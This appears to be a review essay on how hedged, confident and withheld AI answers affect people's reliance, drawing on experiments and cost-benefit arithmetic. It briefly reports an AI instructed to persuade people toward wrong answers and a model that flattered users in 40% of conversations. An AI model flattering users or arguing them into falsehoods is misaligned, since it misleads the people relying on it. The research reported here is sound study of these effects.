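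The researchers then added hedges to 36 moves they knew were wrong, about half of the wrong moves. On those moves, acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge, a significant drop. Right moves never had a hedge in this version, and their acceptance fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance. Participants also accepted fewer of the wrong moves that had no hedge (37%, down from 51%), so the hedges may have made them read the other descriptions more critically.

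With the hedges, participants judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board. But the researchers could place the hedges this well only because they already knew which moves were wrong, and an assistant with that information could correct the mistakes instead of hedging.

### Hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty

For a version that a real assistant could use, Poelitz and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to estimate how likely each available piece was to be the intended one. They added a hedge when the estimated likelihood was spread widely across the pieces. This put hedges on 42 moves, 29 of them wrong and 13 right.

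About 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so the hedges were hardly better than random at marking wrong moves. The table compares how often people accepted the same moves with and without these hedges.

| Move | Description only | With model-based hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
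| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

Participants accepted fewer of the hedged wrong moves, but the drop wasn't significant, and their overall ability to tell right moves from wrong ones didn't improve and may have worsened. The largest change was on right moves that the model had hedged by mistake. Participants accepted nearly nine in ten of these when they saw a description that matched their instruction, but about half when the hedge was added. This suggests that a misplaced hedge can outweigh good evidence in the same message, though the researchers didn't run a statistical test on this result because it covers only 13 moves.

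The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors. In a separate test, adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely raised the model's uncertainty. The model often became almost as confident in the wrong piece as it had been in the right one, rather than dividing its confidence between the candidates. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 had the same weakness. Across the three models, uncertainty separated wrong moves from right ones with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.66.

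The study asked people what they would do with a recorded move, so their choices did not affect a game. In a live game, someone who doubted a right move could ask about it and lose only a few seconds. Still, the two hedged versions used the same wording, and the AI sounded about equally unsure in both. They differed only in which moves the AI hedged, and acceptance of wrong moves was 14 points lower when the researchers chose which ones to hedge.

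### Hedged, neutral and confident explanations

A hedge can also affect how closely people read. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's moral judgment and a step-by-step explanation. Each person saw one example. Some explanations were sound, but in others the researchers had left out an important step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail.

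They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "possibly" in the hedged version and boosters such as "definitely" and "without doubt" in the confident one. Participants said whether the explanation contained an error, then rated their agreement with the judgment and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
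| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People were significantly less likely to report an error when the tone was confident than when it was neutral. Reporting rates for the hedged and neutral versions differed by only about 3 points, well within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that boosters discourage scrutiny than that hedges encourage it. Even the neutral version contained mild hedges such as "likely" and "suggests".

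The figures for tone seem to include sound explanations, where any reported error was a false alarm. Participants reported errors in 16% of sound explanations, 39% of those with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. The three tones average 46%, which is closer to the average for all four types (48%) than to the average for the three flawed types (58%). Some of the effect of tone could therefore be a greater willingness to report errors, whether or not there were any.

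Park and colleagues describe agreement and trust as largely unaffected by tone, but a real effect would have been too small to detect. Among people who read flawed explanations, those who noticed the error rated their agreement 0.78 points lower than those who missed it. The hedged tone led about 10% more participants to report an error than the confident tone did. Even if noticing an error caused the whole drop in agreement, the average would fall by only 0.10 × 0.78, or about 0.08 points, which matches the difference between the two tones in the table.

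There is no objective way to mark a moral judgment right or wrong, so disagreeing with the model doesn't count as good or bad reliance here. The experiment shows that tone can affect scrutiny, but not whether people then make better decisions.

### Null and opposite results

Some attempts to show uncertainty made no difference or had the opposite effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Steyvers and colleagues found that matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates but not their own answers.

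Bo and colleagues had people guess how many beans were in a jar, with advice from an AI. Highlighting uncertain words lowered the share who fully adopted helpful advice from 47% to 30%, and unhelpful advice from 32% to 23%, though only the drop for helpful advice was clearly significant. Highlighting made no significant difference when the researchers counted any movement toward the AI's number as reliance. People still used the advice, but more often settled on a number between their own guess and the AI's.

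That can be a sensible response to doubt about a quantity, but a table of accepted and rejected answers would not show it. On the law school questions, though, people who saw highlighting became more confident after making a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one.

### When a hedge pays

A calculation helps explain why these results differ. Suppose a reader gains b by accepting a right answer, loses c by accepting a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by rejecting an answer. Let w be the share of hedged answers that are wrong, and suppose a hedge lowers acceptance by the same amount, d, for right and wrong answers.

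For each hedged answer, the reader avoids an average loss of w × d × c on wrong answers and gives up an average gain of (1 − w) × d × b on right ones. The hedge helps if

w × d × c > (1 − w) × d × b

The size of the fall, d, cancels out, leaving

w > b / (b + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (c = b), hedging helps only if more than half of the hedged answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (c = 9b), hedging helps if more than a tenth of them are wrong.

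For example, suppose that 30 of 100 hedged answers are wrong and that the hedges lower acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 20 percentage points. The reader then accepts 6 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones. If c = b, this is a net loss of 8b. If c = 9b, it is a net gain of 54b − 14b = 40b. The same hedges can therefore hurt someone settling a bet but help someone choosing a dose, because accepting a wrong answer about a dose can do much more harm.

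These are illustrations, and they depend on the calculation's assumptions. It assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that all answers are equally important, and that the only loss from rejecting an answer is the missed gain. It also leaves out any effect on answers without hedges, such as the extra caution the first-person group seemed to show.

The assumption of an equal fall is often wrong too. If acceptance falls by dᵣ for right answers and d_w for wrong ones, the condition becomes

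w > (b × dᵣ) / (b × dᵣ + c × d_w)

The next table applies this to the medical and puzzle experiments. For the medical questions, it compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group. For the puzzle, it compares the same moves with and without a hedge.

| Hedge | Fall on right answers | Fall on wrong answers | Share that must be wrong if c = b | Share that must be wrong if c = 9b | Actual share wrong |
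|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person, medical questions | 3.0 points | 8.4 points | 26% | 4% | 50% |
| Impersonal, medical questions | 11.7 points | 15.2 points | 43% | 8% | 50% |
| Model-based, puzzle moves | 37 points | 15.8 points | 70% | 21% | 69% |

The researchers placed both kinds of medical hedge at random, but these hedges still pass the test for equal stakes because participants gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, probably after checking. The puzzle hedges narrowly fail it, even though more than two-thirds of the hedged moves were wrong, because participants gave up right moves much more readily than wrong ones. The drops in reliance are uncertain, particularly for the puzzle, so the exact percentages aren't reliable.

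The table also shows how the medical result could reverse with a better AI. If the AI were right 90% of the time and still hedged at random, only 10% of its hedged answers would be wrong. With equal stakes, both kinds of hedge would do more harm than good. With c = 9b, both would still help, assuming readers responded to them the same way.

### Why an accurate assistant's hedges cause underreliance

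Placing hedges well makes them more useful, but it may not be enough when mistakes are rare. Imagine an assistant that gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. It hedges 200 answers, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones. These hedges distinguish wrong answers from right ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72 if the hedge is the only signal, yet 140 of the 200 hedged answers are right.

If the hedge lowers acceptance by 30 points for right and wrong answers alike, readers accept 18 fewer wrong answers and 42 fewer right ones. They end up worse off by 24b if accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good (c = b), but better off by 120b if it does nine times as much (c = 9b). Some underreliance is therefore a normal effect of hedging and doesn't mean that readers have misunderstood the hedge. It is worth accepting when mistakes are harmful enough.

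An assistant rarely knows how bad a mistake would be for a particular reader. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) considers this problem for tests of language models. It proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, which matches the case of c = 9b. The paper says the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but that such harm varies too much between problems, uses and users for this to be practical. It therefore recommends stating the threshold in the instructions.

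*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale and gives the model a requested threshold with each question. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 85%. An assistant could similarly let users request more or less caution. But the paper points out that the scoring only gives the model an incentive and doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

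### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

Instead of hedging a doubtful answer, an assistant can withhold it and say "I don't know". This keeps readers from accepting a wrong answer but also from using a right one. Withholding is like a hedge so strong that every reader rejects the answer, so the same calculation applies.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* estimates how many right answers a model would have to withhold to reduce its error rate. It simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUC of 0.71. When the model withholds its least confident answers until its error rate falls to 5%, it also withholds 52% of its right answers.

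Out of 100 answers, 75 would have been right, and readers would lose 39 of those. They would also avoid 20 to 23 wrong answers, depending on whether the 5% refers to all questions or only to those the model answers. This would leave readers worse off if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but better off once the harm is about twice the benefit. The comparison assumes readers would otherwise accept everything, which is close to what many participants in these experiments did.

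Better discrimination between right and wrong answers reduces the share of right answers withheld, but slowly. At an AUC of 0.85, the top of the range the paper finds for realistic factual questions, the model would still withhold about 28% of its right answers. That share falls below 5% only when the AUC reaches about 0.95. The paper argues for hedging instead of withholding answers, because hedging keeps the right answers available and warns readers about the doubtful ones.

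Hedging has its greatest advantage over withholding when readers can check. Suppose that checking always reveals whether an answer is right and costs k. A reader who checks a right answer can still use it and loses only k, instead of the whole gain b. A reader who checks a wrong answer avoids the loss c but also pays k. If a hedge makes some readers check instead of accepting, it helps when

If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, and checking is a tenth as burdensome as either mistake, hedging helps readers who can check when more than 10% of the hedged answers are wrong. For readers who can only accept or reject an answer, the threshold is 50%. Since 30% of the hypothetical assistant's 200 hedged answers are wrong, its hedges would help readers who could look up the answer but harm those who couldn't.

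Withholding part of an answer can reduce reliance on helpful advice as well as unhelpful advice. Bo and colleagues tested responses that gave the reasoning for a bean count but left out the final calculation. The share of people who moved at all toward helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved toward unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Many people seem to have skipped the calculation rather than use it to judge the advice.

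An assistant that sometimes withholds advice can also change how people respond to the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI adviser for a series of personal finance decisions. It always advised some participants. Others learned that it would advise only selectively, and the researchers withheld its advice at random. The advice was equally good in both groups, and no participant found out whether it was right.

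Selective advice made people who considered themselves financial experts more likely to accept the recommendations they received, but tended to make people who rated their expertise as low less likely to accept them. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that self-rated experts find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment, and that occasional silence gives them a rest. Less confident people may have been counting on the advice. Withholding some of it could hurt them further if it also makes them less willing to accept the good advice that remains.

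## How the reading changes with repeated use

People who use an assistant often can learn how reliable its "I'm sure" is, if they sometimes find out whether its answers were right. Much of the evidence comes from the capital-city game in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin and gave them feedback after every decision. Another group played without feedback, and their choices show how people read the wording before feedback can change their reading.

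### Reading Marvin without feedback

This first group was 25 people in the United States, who each answered 106 questions. They saw only the start of Marvin's response, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. The researchers picked the hardest capitals on a trivia website, so players had little knowledge of their own to use.

Players relied on boosters 89% of the time, plain statements 86% and clear hedges 10%. Phrases in between divided them:

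| Marvin's opening words | Players who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

Each player accounts for four percentage points, so small gaps mean little. "It is very likely it's" was at 56%, below "it is likely it's". The gap between "likely" and "probable" (17 players against 6) is harder to attribute to chance, even though people in surveys assign the two words almost the same probability. Perhaps "it is probable it's" simply sounded odd to the players.

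The result for plain statements matters most in practice, because developers have trained models away from hedging and most answers now carry no confidence marker. Tao and colleagues' raters judged plain statements somewhat less confident than statements with boosters, but a reader can notice that difference and still rely on both.

Players saw the plain statements among dozens of hedges, so they may have taken a missing hedge as a sign of confidence. Someone whose assistant never hedges has less reason to read a missing hedge that way. Zhou and colleagues recommend that models hedge without being asked and use plain statements only for high-confidence answers.

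### Fifty rounds with feedback

Three new groups of 25 played the scored version of the game. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin or always looked up the answer would finish with zero points.

In the calibrated game, right answers came with boosters and wrong ones with hedges. Players began by relying on 94% of boosted answers and 7% of hedged ones. After 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and about 1%. Over the whole game, they made good decisions 97% of the time. They understood the wording from the start, and feedback made them follow it more consistently.

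In the first 20 rounds, five wrong answers came with boosters in the overconfident game, and five right answers came with hedges in the underconfident game. The last 30 rounds of both games were calibrated.

| Game | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

A player who took every phrase at face value would have scored 75% in the opening rounds of either game. The underconfident answers therefore did more harm at first, but the harm didn't last. Players who had seen overconfident errors still made about four bad decisions in the last 30 rounds, while the other groups made about one.

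Most of those four must have been refusals to rely on boosted answers that were right, since these players seldom relied on hedged ones. Refusing was a mistake under the game's rules. About 10 of the 15 boosted answers in the opening rounds had been right, so relying on one was still worth an average of 2 × 0.67 − 1, or about 0.33 points.

The overconfident errors also seem to have affected how players treated hedges. Hedged answers were always wrong, but players relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% in what the paper calls the control setting (the figure is consistent with the calibrated game). Zhou and colleagues conclude that misplaced expressions of confidence lead people to misread hedges too. But players who got no feedback relied on hedged answers about as often, so the errors may only have kept people from learning that these answers were always wrong.

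The groups were small, and the researchers removed the worst-performing 20% of players to weed out people who weren't trying, which raised the average scores. If the 97% describes the best 20 players out of 25, and the other five guessed at random, the full group would have averaged about 88%. In the overconfident game, the cut may have removed careless players or the ones Marvin misled most, so it's unclear which way it biased the comparison. The paper's "long-term" harm is harm over the rest of a single session, in a game where points didn't affect pay.

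### Confidence given as a percentage

A few confident errors did similar damage when the assistant stated its confidence as a number. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, recruited 297 people for betting games of about 60 rounds. The questions were invented and had no real answers, so players had only the AI's stated confidence to judge by. They bet up to 10 cents on whether the AI was right, then learned the outcome.

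In ordinary rounds, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. These ranges overlap only slightly, so the best possible player would judge about 91% of the answers correctly. People who saw only ordinary rounds judged 89% correctly.

Another group saw ten ordinary rounds, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then ordinary rounds again. They bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and judged 78% of answers correctly. Their judgment recovered before their bets did. In the last 20 rounds, they judged 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% for people who had seen no such errors, but they bet only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8.

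One confident error had no clear effect on later bets, but three lowered them. Increasing the number of errors from five to nine didn't lower bets further, although earnings kept falling. After confident errors on one type of question, trivia or mathematics, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that type and 0.5 cents on the other.

Another group saw five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell less, but they went on to earn only 4.2 cents per round, compared with 4.0 cents after confident errors and 5.2 cents in the undisturbed game. Marvin's players, by contrast, had recovered fully from underconfidence. One likely reason is that Marvin's later wording separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so players could quickly see that he had become dependable, while the percentages never gave such clear evidence.

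### Why steady exaggeration is easier to correct

An assistant that exaggerates by the same amount every time is easier to learn from. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of colored dots and an AI's claim about which color had more. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so people could judge the claim only by learning what the AI's percentages meant. The AI was right half the time in all four groups.

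| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high throughout | 55% | 87% |
| Too low throughout | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for constant overconfidence as well as they learned the standard scale, but they had much more trouble with reversed confidence. Even in the last 20 rounds, 44% of the reversed-confidence group got no more than 60% of their judgments right, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

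Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence c, the reader's estimate v follows

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where b is the reader's general trust in the AI and w is how much weight they give its stated confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. A reader with those values takes "50%" to mean about 65%, "90%" to mean 89% and "10%" to mean 29%.

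After each answer, the reader adjusts both numbers by a fraction α of their surprise:

b becomes b + α × (g − v)

w becomes w + α × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

Here g is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The full model has separate values of α for b and w, and for right and wrong answers, but a single value of 0.18 is enough to show the effect. If the AI says "90%" and is wrong, the reader will then take "90%" to mean 76% instead of 89%, and "10%" to mean 43% instead of 29%, so the reader distinguishes less between high and low stated confidence.

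The same process might explain why Marvin's misplaced boosters weakened his hedges, though the model was fitted to percentages, not words. It also suggests why occasional errors are so troublesome. A reader can adjust for a "90%" that always means 70%, but can't tell five wrong boosters from ten right ones that sound the same.

### Confident witnesses who make mistakes

Research on human witnesses found a similar penalty for misplaced confidence. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error hurts a confident witness's credibility more than that of a witness who was unsure about the mistaken detail. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read a court transcript in which a witness was either absolutely sure or admitted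 to being uncertain. Students found the sure witness more credible, but when the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief left, they found the uncertain witness more credible.

In the second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. People believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day.

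MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by suggesting that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only while they have nothing better to go on. Once they see how well someone's confidence matches the facts, they judge by that instead. Marvin's players behaved much like this, and Warren and colleagues' survey participants stopped responding to the format of a chatbot's confidence once they knew whether the chatbot had been right. But people may have reasons to be harsher on witnesses, because a juror who catches a witness in a confident mistake may question the witness's honesty as well as their memory.

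### Assistants that are wrong every time

In all of these experiments, people eventually saw the mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who learned the truth with people who didn't. Participants first answered 30 two-option reasoning questions. They then discussed five of them with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

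The third experiment, with 420 students, is the cleanest comparison because the researchers decided at random who would learn the correct answers. For each student, the AI argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer the student had been very sure of. Some students saw a one-line recommendation instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

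| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, truth shown after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, truth not shown | 38% | 48% |
| One-line recommendation, truth shown | 25% | 6% |
| One-line recommendation, truth not shown | 19% | 16% |

Students who got feedback followed the unreliable AI far less often, but for those who didn't, the AI's record made no significant difference. On the first four questions, students without feedback were much less likely to change their minds when the AI argued for a wrong answer (48%) than for a right one (81%). But resisting individual claims didn't make them more skeptical of the AI on the fifth question.

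Feedback didn't always protect people either. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer every time. After the AI had answered four out of four questions wrong, it still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth, which they had been unsure about, even though they had rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. With two options, an adviser that is always wrong is useful, because the other option is always right. Few students used it that way, just as many people in Li and Steyvers' experiment struggled with reversed confidence.

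These results seem to conflict with the Marvin game, where five errors were enough to make people too cautious. Feedback explains much of the difference. Players in the Marvin game got feedback after every round, and when Jones and colleagues gave feedback in their experiments, a bad record lowered reliance there too.

The 61% needs a different explanation. Marvin's players saw only a few words and could always look the answer up. The students faced a fluent argument from a model told to persuade them, and their only alternative was an answer they doubted. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The students also had only five conversations to learn from, while Marvin's players had 50 rounds. None of the experiments varied the AI's hedging, so they can't show whether "I'm not sure" would have protected anyone.

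In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI on the first question adopted its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. When the AI had a record of good advice, its figure rose only to 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. If so, people who never see an assistant's mistakes will tend to keep the trust they began with.

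### Learning in ordinary use

Outside experiments, feedback is rare and often late. As Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly ask about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting errors. The results of financial or career advice may take months to appear and depend on many things besides the advice. Some questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer.

Even immediate feedback often leaves people's stated opinions unchanged. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people each used an AI for 30 rounds of grammar, travel and picture questions. After learning whether each answer was right, people rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67% of rounds, the rating didn't move at all. When it did move, the change was on average close to what a standard formula recommends:

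new estimate = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Suppose someone starts out expecting 70% of an assistant's answers to be right, gives that estimate the weight of 10 past answers, and then counts each new right or wrong answer equally. After one wrong answer, their estimate should drop to 7/11, or 64%. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged rating doesn't prove that someone learned nothing, since their estimate may have changed too little for them to bother moving the slider.

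Learning what a single phrase means could take most of a year. Suppose an assistant tells someone "I'm sure" five times a week, and they find out the truth about one such answer in ten. After 40 weeks, they know how 20 of the answers turned out. If 16 were right, the true share of "I'm sure" answers that are right could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Liu and Cohan found that GPT-5's phrases reflected different levels of confidence on different sets of questions, so what someone learns on one subject may not apply to another.

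By then, the company may also have replaced the model. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues ran their fourth experiment, so they had to switch to GPT-5. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 had flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 did so in 8%. If how often a model writes "I'm sure" changed by that much, its regular users would have an outdated idea of what the phrase means.

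Long-term studies don't yet show how much people learn despite these obstacles. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), controlled studies of repeated AI use typically last weeks, while field studies can follow people for longer but can't establish causes. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time, though they recognized its imperfections. They could have sensibly learned that the tool was useful or grown complacent, and a rise in trust alone doesn't show which.

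A study of how people learn to read hedges would need to record which answers they relied on and which of those were right. Asking users how their habits have changed isn't enough, because their accounts can be inaccurate. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some people who said they checked a model's output completely had also accepted its summaries without question.

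## Which part of an answer is hedged, and whether readers check it

Many experiments on hedging use answers that make a single claim, such as the name of a capital. Assistants often write whole paragraphs. Suppose someone who takes lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. An assistant replies with four claims: ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, it can make lisinopril less effective, an occasional dose is usually fine for people with healthy kidneys, and the most to take without medical advice is 1,200 mg a day. The assistant could express doubt in at least three ways:

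- An opening hedge: "I'm not sure, but ibuprofen can raise blood pressure..."
- A hedge or booster on each claim: "Ibuprofen can certainly raise blood pressure... I think the limit is 1,200 mg a day, but I'm not sure of that figure."
- A standing notice under every answer: "This AI can make mistakes."

Suppose the model is 98% confident in each of the first three claims and 60% confident in the daily limit. If mistakes in different claims are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is 0.98³ × 0.60, or 56%. An opening hedge that conveyed 56% would be accurate, but it would give the reader as much reason to doubt the first claim as the last. Hedging each claim separately directs the reader to the daily limit. If they look it up on the packet, the chance that they end up with four right claims rises to 0.98³, or 94%. The standing notice appears under every answer, so it doesn't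 help the reader judge this one.

Opening hedges become less useful as answers get longer. An answer with 20 claims, each 98% likely to be right, has about a one-in-three chance of containing a mistake. An assistant that opened every such answer with a hedge would hedge most of its long answers. Hedging each claim has a drawback too. The ibuprofen answer already uses words like "can" and "usually" to describe how the drug affects different people, and a reader could mistake them for doubt about the facts.

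### Standing notices

Standing notices are easy for companies to add but seem to have little effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) ran a randomized trial with medical students who used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning. The warning made no significant difference to whether students took ChatGPT's advice.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, compared 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a message about AI's unreliability made people more skeptical of AI in general, but false claims written by AI still influenced them just as much. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in another study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A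 notice such as "this assistant often gets doses wrong" might work better than "this AI can make mistakes", though the evidence is limited.

The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested helped with law school questions, but those readers had already worked out their own answers to compare with the advice. They also saw the disclaimer for only a few minutes. People who see the same notice under every answer for a year will probably stop reading it.

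### Marking words, arguments or the whole answer

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compares three ways of showing where a model is unsure. The researchers asked 192 people in the United States, nearly all with university degrees, eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same AI responses, which were right on four questions and wrong on four, and could follow links in the responses or use a search panel beside them.

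Each of four groups had 48 people. The first group saw no sign of uncertainty. The second saw a red bar with a single percentage for the whole response. The third saw a diagram that split the response into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red, with darker shades for more uncertainty. None of the displays used hedging words.

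| What the group saw | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of uncertainty | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Bar for the whole response | 66% | 4.09* | 62% |
| Diagram of the arguments | 67% | 3.96* | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 73%* | 4.16 | 65% |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw no sign of uncertainty. Highlighting raised agreement by about six points on both right and wrong answers, so it didn't help people tell them apart. Agreement may have risen because most words had little or no red on them, which readers took as a sign that those words were correct.

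Highlighting can also mark the wrong thing. A model may be uncertain whether to write "large" or "big" but not about the fact itself, or it may be confident in every word of a false sentence. Bo and colleagues point out that readers need to know this to interpret the highlighting correctly. Some participants in the medical experiment said the highlighting helped them see what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

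The diagram didn't change agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI. Twelve people in this group gave reasons for not checking at all, compared with five who saw the bar and four who saw highlighting. One said the AI had already summarized all the key information. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking outside sources.

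This may have done less harm than it seems. The paper's breakdown suggests that searches dropped mostly for questions the AI got right, from 27% to 15%, and barely changed for those it got wrong, from 33% to 32%. If so, the diagram spared people some needless searches. Link clicks seem to have dropped for wrong answers too, but the paper's figures for links aren't fully consistent.

The experiment can't show that the size of the marked part caused these differences, because the displays also differed in format and in how the researchers estimated uncertainty. They based the shading on word probabilities, but used the model's ratings of its own confidence for the bar and the diagram. The results give reason not to assume that more detail makes people more careful, but they don't show how people would respond to "I think" or "probably" attached to each claim.

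### Helping readers find and act on doubt

Even well-placed marks leave readers to work out what might be wrong and how to check it. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long AI answers and highlight whatever they doubted. Participants highlighted single dates and names, whole paragraphs, and links between statements. For example, one sentence dated a supernova to 1054, while another said astronomers first detected it in 1968. Participants preferred to search the web for names and dates, but to ask the model again about vague explanations. They left some doubts unchecked because the point didn't matter much.

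The researchers then built U-Lens, a program that lists the doubtful points in an answer in order of priority. For each one, it explains what might be wrong, such as a confused location, and recommends searching for a source, asking another model, asking the same model to clarify, or leaving the point unresolved.

Eighteen regular AI users, aged 18 to 26, tested U-Lens. They had to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate and could check only five points. Each person did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

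| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text with no error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Checked points judged correctly | 63% | 73% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the last was not. With U-Lens, nearly every point people checked contained a real error, yet they misjudged more than a quarter of them. After finding a doubtful claim, a reader still has to find good evidence and interpret it correctly.

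U-Lens also made some people less attentive to the rest of the text. One participant, speaking of errors in unmarked sentences, said "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six of the 18 participants worried that their reading would be fragmented or that they would understand the whole answer less well. The experiment counted wasted checks but not the errors that people left in the text, so it doesn't show whether the finished versions were more accurate.

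### Hedges that name a next step

The hedge "I'm not sure about the daily limit, so check it with a pharmacist" identifies the doubtful claim and where to check it. This should make checking more worthwhile, because readers spend less time deciding where to look. Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being right and a mistake would waste an hour. Not checking loses 6 minutes on average, so a ten-minute search isn't worthwhile, but a one-minute check is if the answer names the right page.

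The closest evidence comes from U-Lens, which combined next steps with ranking and explanations, so the effect of the next steps alone is unknown. Participants followed its main recommendation in 43 of 90 checks. Ten of the 18 participants said it helped them decide what to ask or look for, even if they chose a different way to check. Blanchard and colleagues also conclude that cues work better when they make checking easier.

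A suggested next step can lose its value when it is repeated. If an assistant ends every health answer with "consult a professional", the advice becomes another standing disclaimer. "Check the daily limit on the packet" is more useful because it applies to few other answers.

### Explaining why the AI is uncertain

An assistant could also explain why it is unsure, for example because two sources disagree. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people. Each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen.

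One group also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty that showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. Another saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage restated.

| | Reasons for uncertainty | Reasons for verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
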